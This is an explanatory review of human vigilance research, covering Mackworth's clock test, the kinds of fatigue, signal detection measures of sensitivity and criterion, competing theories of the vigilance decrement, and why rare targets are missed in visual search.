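# How Fatigue Affects the Detection of Rare Anomalies and Routine Checking

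## What are vigilance, fatigue, anomaly detection and routine verification?

Vigilance is watching for infrequent, unpredictable events over a long period. Air traffic controllers, factory inspectors, long-distance drivers, nurses who monitor vital signs, and operators of highly automated power plants all do it. Psychologists have studied vigilance in the laboratory since the 1940s, largely because people are bad at it. As a watch goes on, people detect fewer events or take longer to respond to them. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

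Much other safety work involves checking known items against a known standard, one after another, and recording an answer for each. Tired people do both watching and checking, so it matters in practice whether fatigue impairs watching more. This is hard to determine, partly because "fatigue" covers several conditions and partly because people miss things for more than one reason.

### Mackworth's clock

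Laboratory research on vigilance began with a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. Despite extensive training and every reason to concentrate, they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth received the commission in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field. He published the results in 1948.

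Mackworth's "Clock Test" reproduced the tedium of the radar watch in a much simpler task. A six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the double jump. Accounts differ on how often this happened. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one step in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or about one in 150. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

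*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy on the two-hour watch fell by about 10 percent after only 30 minutes, then declined more gradually until the end. Shalev describes the early drop as drastic and performance after it as simply low. Both accounts place much of the decline early, but half-hour scoring periods are too coarse to show how early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, made this criticism of vigilance research generally, because averages over 10 to 30 minutes hide the part of the curve that changes fastest.

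Teichner pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss of detections was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, and he assumed that tired eyes explained the difference. Mackworth's clock used a moving signal, a pointer stepping round a dial, so some of the decline in detections may have come from the eyes rather than from attention. The size of that decline can't be assumed to hold for other tasks, but many later experiments have reproduced the decline itself.

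### Watching for anomalies and checking items

Anomaly detection means noticing a rare event without knowing in advance when it will happen or, sometimes, what form it will take. An operator does this when watching a control-room display overnight. Routine verification means checking specified items against a known standard at expected moments, with a response required each time. A driver does this when ticking off a checklist before departure (doors shut, brakes tested, lights working).

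| | Watching the display | Ticking off the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| How often does something call for a response? | Rarely, perhaps not once in a shift | At every item |
| Does the person know in advance what to look for? | Sometimes only in outline | Yes, the list names it |
| Does the person know when to look? | No | Yes |
| Must the person respond to each item? | No, silence is the normal response | Yes |

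These differences can occur separately, and most experiments vary only one or two of them. Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a double jump of the pointer looked like, but not when one would happen. Teichner likewise chose his 37 studies to have only one kind of signal, in a small known area, so that the main unknown was when it would appear. Laboratory vigilance research is therefore much more relevant to rare events at unknown times than to events that no one has described beforehand, although a control-room operator may face both.

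*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that, in experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, observers detected signals more accurately and quickly when signals came more often, and also did better when the intervals between signals were regular. The timing of the harmless events between signals also matters. If these events come at regular intervals, the observer can rest in the gaps. When experimenters made the intervals irregular, so that participants had to watch continuously, detection got worse.

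*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* distinguishes "executive" from "arousal" vigilance by whether a response is always required. Executive vigilance is the ability to monitor for infrequent signals and decide each time whether the critical one has appeared. Arousal vigilance is the ability to keep reacting quickly to an occasional stimulus that always requires a response. One computer test, the ANTI-Vea, measures both in a single session. On 20% of trials, an arrow is out of line with its neighbours and the participant has to notice it. On another 20%, a countdown appears and the participant stops it by pressing any key. Both events are equally common, so frequency cannot explain a difference in performance between them. Stopping a countdown resembles routine checking in that a response is always required, and perhaps also in that the participant knows exactly what will appear. It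 is still a poor stand-in for a checklist, because the countdown's onset is unpredictable and there is no standard to compare anything with.

Working through a checklist also involves detecting rare events, since most items pass and a failed one may be as unusual as an alarm in the control room. Requiring a response to every item ensures that the person does something at each step, but it doesn't ensure that they look at what they are checking.

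Researchers use the word "vigilance" in different ways. Mackworth used it to mean a psychological readiness to perceive and respond. Neurophysiologists use it for a level of wakefulness, and many psychologists treat it as another name for sustained attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* distinguishes vigilance from sustained attention by intensity. In its example, driving down a long, empty highway calls for vigilance, while driving through a city at rush hour calls for sustained attention. Routine checking is often closer to city driving because it keeps the person busy.

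### Several conditions that people call fatigue

An operator who misses a warning at four in the morning may be fatigued for several reasons. She may have been watching the screen for two hours without a break (time on task), and she may have slept too little or been awake too long (sleep loss). She is also near the low point of the daily body clock, when alertness drops even in people who have slept. Finally, she may still be feeling the effects of several hours of hard mental work she did before coming to the screen. An ordinary night shift can combine all four, so a finding that "tired" night workers miss more warnings does not identify the cause.

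*Readability Research* (2021), a review of research on reading, distinguishes daily changes in alertness from the fatigue caused by demanding tasks. It treats the vigilance decrement, which people often confuse with fatigue, as a separate effect that grows with time on task. By this strict definition, Mackworth's observers were not fatigued after half an hour. Most people would say they were tired of the task, even if not tired in general. That broader sense of fatigue is more useful here, as long as the kind of fatigue is specified for each claim.

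Evidence that sleep loss and time on task differ comes from the psychomotor vigilance task, a reaction-time test that researchers developed in the 1980s to measure the effects of sleep deprivation. Participants watch a screen and press a key as soon as a timer starts, typically for ten minutes or less. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of vigilance research, reports moderate to large effects of partial and total sleep loss even in versions as short as three minutes. The effect of time on task can build up only a little in three minutes, so participants who had lost sleep were already impaired close to the start.

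The conditions can also compound one another. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work in which sleep deprivation appeared to worsen the decline over a watch. They need different remedies. A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, but one would not expect it to replace a night's sleep.

### Signal detection theory

Observers may report fewer signals late in a watch because they perceive them less well. Signal detection theory offers a second possibility, that they perceive the signals just as well but have become less willing to report them. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent presented this idea to vigilance researchers at a symposium in 1961, and papers applying the theory to vigilance had begun to appear by 1963.

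On any one occasion, a target is either present or absent, and the observer either reports one or stays silent. When a target is present, a report is a hit and silence is a miss. When no target is present, a report is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of targets that the observer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without a target on which the observer reports one. The miss rate and the correct rejection rate can be calculated from these two by subtracting each from one.

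The theory then assumes that each look at the display gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. The amount varies from look to look, because displays and nervous systems are noisy. Harmless items produce one bell curve of evidence, and targets produce another with the same spread but a higher average. (The assumption of equal spread gives the "equal-variance" model its name.) Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. If d′ is zero the observer cannot tell targets from anything else. The response criterion, c, is the amount of evidence the observer demands before reporting, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c is conservative: the observer wants more evidence and makes fewer reports. The two rates follow:

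hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below x. Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The hit formula gives the share of the target curve, centred at d′/2, that lies above the cut-off c. The false alarm formula gives the same share for the harmless curve, centred at −d′/2. Researchers work backwards from the two rates to find d′ and c. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is minus half the sum of those two z values. Many older papers give the criterion as β instead, which is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the cut-off. The natural logarithm of β equals c times d′.

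In a hypothetical watch, an observer begins with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, and the hit rate later falls from 84% to 69%. At least three different changes could produce that fall.

| State of the observer | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
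| Inattentive 18% of the time | 2 when attending | 0 when attending | 69% | 13% |

An experimenter who counted only hits could not tell the last three rows apart. False alarms separate them, though not perfectly. The bottom row describes lapses, when the observer is not processing the task at all and so produces neither hits nor false alarms. Its 69% hit rate and 13% false alarm rate give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.3, as if the observer had become both less sensitive and more cautious. Klein and Feltmate likewise note that in real data, periods of inattention are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. Which of these changes causes the decrement is still disputed.

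The theory also has a practical weakness in vigilance experiments because observers make very few false alarms. An observer who makes one false alarm in 500 harmless events has a rate of 0.2%, and one who makes three has a rate of 0.6%. If the hit rate is unchanged, those two extra false alarms lower the estimate of d′ by about 0.37. Teichner excluded such measures from his analysis because of this problem and because he doubted whether observers could know how likely a signal was. Two reviewers of the period, Swets and Kristofferson, preferred to change the experiments by using weaker signals, with a d′ between 1 and 2, and aiming for false alarm rates above 2%.

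When a display runs continuously, researchers must also define what counts as a false alarm. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, used a computerised clock test with 32 double jumps in about 33 minutes. A key press within a second of a double jump was a hit, and a press outside the permitted window was a false alarm. Under a rule like that, an observer who notices a double jump but presses too late scores both a miss and a false alarm.

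### What would count as asymmetric degradation

Asymmetric degradation means that fatigue reduces performance more in anomaly detection than in routine verification. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of fatigue depends on the task. Showing it requires measuring performance on both tasks in rested people and in fatigued people.

Suppose rested people catch 80% of anomalies and get 98% of routine checks right. If fatigue lowers those figures to 77% and 95%, performance on each task has dropped three points. People are still much worse at catching anomalies, but they were when rested too. That may be a good reason to worry about anomaly detection, but it isn't evidence that fatigue affects it more than routine checking. If the figures instead fall to 60% and 95%, fatigue has lowered anomaly detection by 20 points and routine checking by three.

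Even that result depends somewhat on the scale. Missed anomalies doubled, from 20% to 40%, while routine errors rose by a factor of 2.5, from 2% to 5%, so the routine task declined more in proportional terms. Converting the success rates to z values gives losses of about 0.59 for anomaly detection and 0.41 for the routine task. Anomaly detection again declines more, but the gap is much smaller than in percentage points. The scale matters because one task is hard and people do the other almost perfectly when rested. A better experiment would start both tasks at the same success rate and measure them in the same units. The ANTI-Vea uses different units for its two parts, hit rate for the executive part and reaction time for the arousal part, and there is no obvious way to convert between missed signals and milliseconds.

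Klein and Feltmate re-plot an experiment from the 1960s that comes closer. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for one that was slightly larger than the rest. Targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the condition. As the session went on, participants adopted a stricter criterion, and the shift was greater where targets were rarer. Time on task and target frequency therefore interacted in their effect on willingness to report a target, but sensitivity, averaged over the conditions, did not change with time. The experiment varied only how often targets appeared, so it did not test the other differences between watching and checking.

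## Why do people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on?

A falling hit rate can reflect lower sensitivity, a more conservative criterion for reporting signals, or more frequent lapses of attention. Psychologists have argued since 1963 about how much each contributes. The answer helps determine whether fatigue harms watching more than checking. Lapses of attention will impair performance on almost any task, whereas a growing reluctance to report should do the most harm when signals are rare.

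False alarms help to show why people detect fewer signals. They rise if sensitivity falls while the criterion stays neutral, and they fall if the observer adopts a stricter criterion or has lapses and doesn't respond. Such lapses reduce hits and false alarms by the same proportion, whereas a stricter criterion reduces false alarms by a much larger proportion than hits. These patterns are clear only when one cause is at work and there are enough false alarms to count. Many vigilance experiments don't meet both conditions.

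### Opposite findings in 1963

In 1963, two teams published vigilance experiments that used signal detection theory and reached different conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and found that observers grew more cautious about reporting signals over a watch, while their sensitivity held steady. J. F. Mackworth and M. M. Taylor used a smoothly moving clock hand that occasionally paused for a moment, and found that sensitivity to the pauses declined. It declined even in a forced-choice version, where observers had to pick which of several alternatives contained the signal. Caution can't explain that decline, because observers had to give an answer every time.

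Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's participants did not detect fewer signals as time went on, so there was no decrement for the shift in their criterion to explain. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment, in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and some flashes were slightly brighter. Participants had to answer yes or no to every flash and say whether they were sure. Sensitivity again held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that it might fall only in tasks that place heavy demands on the senses. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen a decline in versions of their task ranging from easy (d′ of 3.0) to hard (d′ of 1.0), and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

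The smoothly moving clock is a more likely explanation for the loss of sensitivity. When Swets and Kristofferson reviewed the field in 1970, they found more than ten experiments with no such loss. The evidence for one came largely from Mackworth and Taylor's paper and five other studies by one or the other of them, all using the same clock. J. F. Mackworth also compared that clock with the jumping one that Norman Mackworth had used in the 1940s, and found a loss only with the smooth one. The decline in detections on the jumping clock, which made vigilance famous, may therefore have had little to do with how well observers could see the double jump. That would also make tired eyes a less likely explanation for the decline.

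In another of J. F. Mackworth's experiments, observers looked for occasional brighter flashes among ordinary ones. Their sensitivity fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 more studies. Observers in these studies consistently adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal, and this often accounted for the whole decline in hits. Where sensitivity (d′) did fall significantly, it fell by around 20%.

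### Fast events and remembered standards

To predict which tasks make observers less sensitive as a watch goes on, Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies distinguished simultaneous tasks from successive ones. In a simultaneous task, the display shows everything the observer needs, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the display with a remembered standard, as when both lights are dimmer than usual. Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with rapid events, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so. In all other cases, he attributed the decline in hits to a change in the observer's criterion for reporting a signal.

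Parasuraman supported the rule with two experiments. In one, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. The simultaneous group heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone inside them. The successive group heard a tone each time and listened for one that was slightly louder. Everyone rated their confidence after every sound, which gave a fuller measure of sensitivity than hits and false alarms alone. Both hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but sensitivity declined only in the fast successive one. In the other experiment, people watched lights. Hits fell whether they were looking for one dimmer light, a small circle inside one of the lights, or a dimming of both lights together. Sensitivity fell only in the last task, which required people to remember how bright the lights usually were.

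People who monitor equipment often have to compare what they observe with a remembered standard. An operator listening for a faulty pump, for example, compares its sound with a memory of how it usually sounds. On a checklist, the correct reading can be printed next to the item. If the rule is right, a printed standard should help protect sensitivity, although none of these experiments tested a checklist.

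The rule looked too narrow by 1995, when See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies dating from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time, which roughly reflects how much the change varied from person to person. The average was 0.71. A small decline in d′ could produce this average if nearly everyone showed one, so it doesn't mean that d′ fell by 0.71.

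| Judgement | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
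| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

Sensory material differs in physical properties such as brightness or loudness, while symbolic material consists of letters, digits or words. The rows Klein and Feltmate reproduce add up to 136 conditions rather than 138. Their average, weighted by the number of conditions, is about 0.64, so the published mean may use a different weighting.

Under Parasuraman's rule, only fast successive tasks should show a loss in the ability to tell signals from non-signals. The largest effect in the table is for slow simultaneous tasks, though it comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues also fitted a regression to the individual conditions, which partly supported the rule. For successive tasks with sensory material, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. Simultaneous tasks with symbolic material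 showed a weaker rise, up to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, the predicted loss was slightly smaller at faster event rates. See and colleagues concluded that observers do lose this ability, and in many more situations than researchers had believed.

Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, questioned why remembered standards matter. Comparing something with a memory may take longer, so an observer who slows down will miss more deadlines in a successive task without being any worse at the judgement. They gave 57 students a 40-minute task with 1,200 displays of two coloured letters, of which 40 required a response. One group had to notice when the letters or their colours differed, while the other had to notice a red "p" with a blue "d", a combination they held in memory. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed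 on screen to suit each student. Over the 40 minutes, the memory group declined more steeply than the other group only if late responses were scored as misses. Parasuraman's rule may therefore partly reflect how experimenters score late answers, although in a control room a late answer can be as bad as none.

### Too few false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these experiments could not have measured sensitivity properly. The false-alarm rate in modern vigilance tasks is often at or near zero from the start. When observers then adopt a stricter criterion, their hit rate falls but their false-alarm rate can barely fall, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity even if only the criterion has changed.

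When false alarms are rare, a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. For example, a hypothetical observer has a true d′ of 4 throughout the watch and sees 100 harmless events in each half. In the first half her criterion is 0.5, which gives a hit rate of 93% and an expected 0.6 false alarms. In the second half it rises to 1, which gives a hit rate of 84% and an expected 0.1 false alarms. The most likely number of false alarms in each half is zero. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly replace the zero with half a false alarm. If she makes no false alarms in either half, her estimated d′ therefore drops from about 4.1 to 3.6, although her sensitivity hasn't changed. Her estimated criterion rises by only half as much as her real one.

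To demonstrate the problem, Thomson and colleagues ran a 12-minute online experiment in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. The second group also saw 50 lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. People are more likely to respond to lures by mistake, so including them raises the false-alarm rate from near zero. When the researchers counted every response, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, people still became more cautious but no longer seemed to lose sensitivity.

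In their 2017 reply, *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues pointed to the large effects in the 1995 meta-analysis and noted that a low false alarm rate distorts estimates of the criterion as well as of d′. They also objected that participants could do the experiment anywhere and with anyone present, and that nobody had shown that an online watch is equivalent to one in a laboratory. The lures also created three kinds of item instead of two, so an observer could have one cut-off between objects and lures and another between lures and targets, with three separate sensitivities to measure. Comparing only lures and targets leaves most of what people saw out of the analysis.

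Some of this is persuasive. One short online experiment with words can't overturn decades of work with lights and tones, and Klein and Feltmate also think Thomson and colleagues ignored too much of that work. But showing that the criterion estimates are also unreliable doesn't make the d′ estimates more reliable. Fraulini and colleagues also argue that the many ordinary words would use up the mental resources people need to tell targets from lures. If so, people should have got worse at telling them apart over the 12 minutes, but Thomson and colleagues found that they did not.

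The choice of statistic also affects whether sensitivity appears to fall. Some researchers prefer A′, which they often describe as free of the bell-curve assumptions behind d′. McCarley and colleagues simulated observers whose true sensitivity never changed and found that A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction. An alternative that adds half a response to each count worked much better when false alarm rates were near zero. The credibility of a measured loss of sensitivity therefore depends on how the researchers calculated it and how many false alarms occurred.

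### Varying the strength of the signal

Even perfect estimates of the hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to separate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got around this by varying signal strength. Plotting the share of events that people report against signal strength gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve toward stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive observer misses even obvious signals. Guesses made during lapses raise the bottom.

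They compared the curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) ran an online replication with 129 people, reported in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*. Participants judged whether the gap between two marks was wider than a set amount. Between the first and last four minutes, the evidence was decisive for more lapses and strong for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" for lower sensitivity, the weakest grade on the scale that Bayesian statisticians use. A preprint with similar stimuli, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, reports changes in the criterion, lapses and guesses, but none in sensitivity.

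*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022), the largest analysis of this kind, covers 553 people who took the ANTI-Vea, the test in which an arrow is occasionally out of line with its neighbours. It found a stricter criterion and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity. An earlier analysis, which used A′ on ANTI-Vea data from a large comparison of laboratory and online testing, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. According to Klein and Feltmate, the evidence pointed to lapses instead once psychometric curves replaced A′. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants did lose some sensitivity because they had to remember a standard, and their memory of it blurred with time. Detecting an out-of-line arrow requires no such memory because its neighbours are on the screen. This explanation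 resembles Parasuraman's rule but attributes the loss to fading memory rather than failing perception. It doesn't explain why the online replication, which also relied on a remembered standard, found so little loss.

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends a task that brings on the decrement within about three minutes, so that researchers can repeat it many times in a session. People watch a stream of images and report any that stay on screen slightly longer than the rest. The article contains no new data, but Skinner's group has presented two experiments with the task at conferences. The first, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), had 56 people respond only to the long images. Sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter. The second, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize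 the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), had people label every image "short" or "long". The criterion rose by about 0.07 in each five-minute block, but sensitivity did not change significantly. People also increasingly failed to respond at all, but these omissions did not cause the criterion shift.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they had different response rules. In the first, people responded only when they saw a target, so a lapse in attention looked like a "no target" answer and distorted the estimate of d′. In the second, every image needed an answer, so a lapse showed up as a missing response. However, the images in the second experiment also stayed on screen about twice as long, so the pace differed too. The second experiment is also relevant to routine checking because people still drifted toward the answer that was usually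 right, even though they had to respond to every item.

The decline in detection can also be close to zero. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine monitoring a network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and pressed a key if they thought the set came from malicious activity. Numbers from malicious activity averaged above 500, while those from normal activity averaged below 500. Malicious sets made up 20% of the sets shown. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, and the data were compatible with no decline.

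Although performance stayed steady, some of the model's parameters changed. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the chance that a person guessed "malicious" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. The random error in people's estimates of the average shrank, so their sensitivity improved, perhaps because of practice or because they began to take in more of the four numbers. These changes were small and partly cancelled each other out, and the criterion did not change. The high guessing rates are odd, since someone who has looked away would be unlikely to press a key more than half the time. The model's "lapses" may therefore include much careless responding as well as true inattention.

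### Resources, wandering minds and effort

Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would explain everything in vigilance research, and Klein and Feltmate still agree. But several theories make different predictions about sensitivity, the criterion and lapses, so experiments can show what each one explains.

Resource theory is the best-known explanation. Its supporters compare attention to a store of energy that a demanding task drains faster than the brain can refill it. As the store runs down, the observer processes each event less well and sensitivity falls, most of all when events come quickly and place demands on memory. The theory replaced an older view that vigilance tasks are dull but easy, and that detection declines because they provide too little stimulation. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which participants rated the mental workload of such tasks as high. Fraulini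 and colleagues add physiological evidence that blood flow in the brain slows over a watch, and slows more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones.

Newer experiments fit this theory poorly. Participants in the network-monitoring task rated their mental effort at about 80 out of 100, did arithmetic on 40 displays a minute, and became more sensitive. The psychometric-curve studies only sometimes find a loss of sensitivity, and it is usually the least certain of the changes they report. The blood-flow results are also hard to interpret, because blood flow might fall when people try less hard as well as when their mental resources are depleted.

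If mind-wandering is the cause instead, lapses should increase during the watch, and they did in all the psychometric-curve studies. In one version of this explanation, mindlessness theory, repetition makes people's responses automatic, so they stop engaging with the task. Gyles and colleagues note that their average estimated lapse rate of about 6% closely matches an earlier study in which people reported being off-task 6.09% of the times they were asked. But so few lapses cannot explain large decrements. In an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, cited in the same article, the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between two six-minute blocks. For lapses alone to cause that drop, people would have had to be inattentive for at least another third of the time.

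In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in which the total supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. This would explain why vigilance tasks feel effortful even as minds wander. Gartenberg and colleagues built a similar computer model, with "microlapses" lasting tens of milliseconds that become more frequent over time. A few microlapses only slow a response, but many can cause a miss. Eye-tracking in their letter task fitted the model. As the session went on, people took longer to move their eyes from one letter to the next and then to respond, and the slowing was similar whether or not they had to remember a standard. Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues found in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability* that the timing of the brain's responses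 also becomes less regular during prolonged attention.

Researchers disagree about what this account predicts, which weakens it. Gyles and colleagues take it to imply lower sensitivity, because less attention reaches the task. Gartenberg and colleagues think it implies that sensitivity stays the same and only the focus of attention suffers. In 1962 the reviewers Frankmann and Adams complained that vigilance theories were too loosely worded to test properly, and their complaint still applies to this account.

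Observers may also be able to keep going but see less and less reason to. Watching a dull display keeps them from attending to anything else, and after half an hour with few targets it may not seem worth the effort. Researchers can test this by making the effort more rewarding without making the task easier. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which some participants received regular reports on how they were doing. Without feedback, d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes. With feedback it fell by 0.40, and the criterion also shifted less. If people had run out of some mental resource, learning their scores should not have restored so much of their performance. But feedback may also have given them a short break or taught them what to look for, so the improvement can't be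 attributed to motivation alone. Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch made a difference, but urging observers to be especially attentive did not. If unwillingness were the whole problem, we might expect the urging to have helped.

### Matching the true signal rate

None of these theories explains well why the criterion shifts so reliably. Craig proposed in 1978 that observers adjust how often they report a target until it matches how often they think targets occur, which psychologists call probability matching. People tend to start a watch expecting too many targets, sometimes because they have practised with frequent ones. Suppose a display produces 10 real targets an hour and a new observer reports 15, of which nine are correct. As she learns how rare targets are, she cuts back to 10 reports, of which perhaps eight are correct. Her hits and false alarms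 have both fallen, though neither her sensitivity nor her attention has declined. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that reports typically outnumbered targets early on, then fell toward one per target.

Growing more cautious is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible. With a d′ of 2 and targets in 2% of events, an observer who treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad would do best with a c of about 1.95, and would then detect only 17% of the targets. This is a poor policy for an inspector or a radar operator, because most safety work treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm, but experience of the task alone will tend to push people toward it.

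In the network-monitoring experiment, half the sets were malicious during practice but only 20% were afterwards. This ought to have encouraged participants' criterion to drift, but it didn't. Gyles and colleagues suggest that this was because the instructions had given participants an exact number to remember, 500. Their guesses, for which they had no such number, did move in the expected direction. If this is right, criterion drift is a greater risk when people must work out for themselves how unusual something has to be before they report it than when they make routine checks against a stated limit.

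Fraulini and colleagues point out that Craig himself regarded probability matching as a by-product of poor training, and they don't accept it as typical of vigilance tasks. Probability matching also doesn't easily explain why rest helps. Norman Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock, yet they can hardly have forgotten in that time how rare the double jumps were. Learning the signal rate may explain much of the criterion shift in a first session, but something that rest can reverse must also contribute to the decline.

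## Why are rare targets missed even by rested people?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, because prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target. Many of the targets inspectors look for are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. Rarity alone may therefore explain why a tired inspector misses a target.

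The tendency to miss rare targets differs from the vigilance decrement. In most vigilance experiments, the signal lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. But a mammogram or a scanned bag stays on the screen until the inspector moves on, and the inspector has to give an answer for each one, as in a routine check.

### Searching simulated baggage

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered displays that mimicked X-rayed bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When the researchers compared targets that differed in frequency, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones.

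Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. People missed 41% of targets over 4,000 displays at 1% prevalence, but 11% over the first 100 displays at 34%. The higher miss rate comes from 40 times as many displays, so time on task may have contributed to it. This problem is common in prevalence research because an experimenter who wants 20 targets needs 40 displays at 50% prevalence but 2,000 at 1%.

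In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* partly separated the effect of rarity from that of fatigue by varying the order of the blocks. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half started with the block in which tools were rarest, and half finished with it. The order made no systematic difference, so growing tired over the 80-minute session can't explain the results. Fatigue within the rarest block is harder to rule out because it had five times as many displays as the others, although everyone could take a break after every 200.

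| Displays with a tool | Number of displays | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The false alarms fell along with the hits. For the group that could not make corrections, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. The d′ values agree this closely partly by luck, because each condition had only about four to seven false alarms. But a stricter criterion with stable sensitivity matches the wider literature. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion was stricter at low prevalence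 by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Few inspectors get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory experiments may overstate the effect at work. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they count more borderline items as targets. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large prevalence effect, but they announced the prevalence on screen before every 200 displays. Perhaps the effect depends on people knowing how rare targets are, however they learn it.

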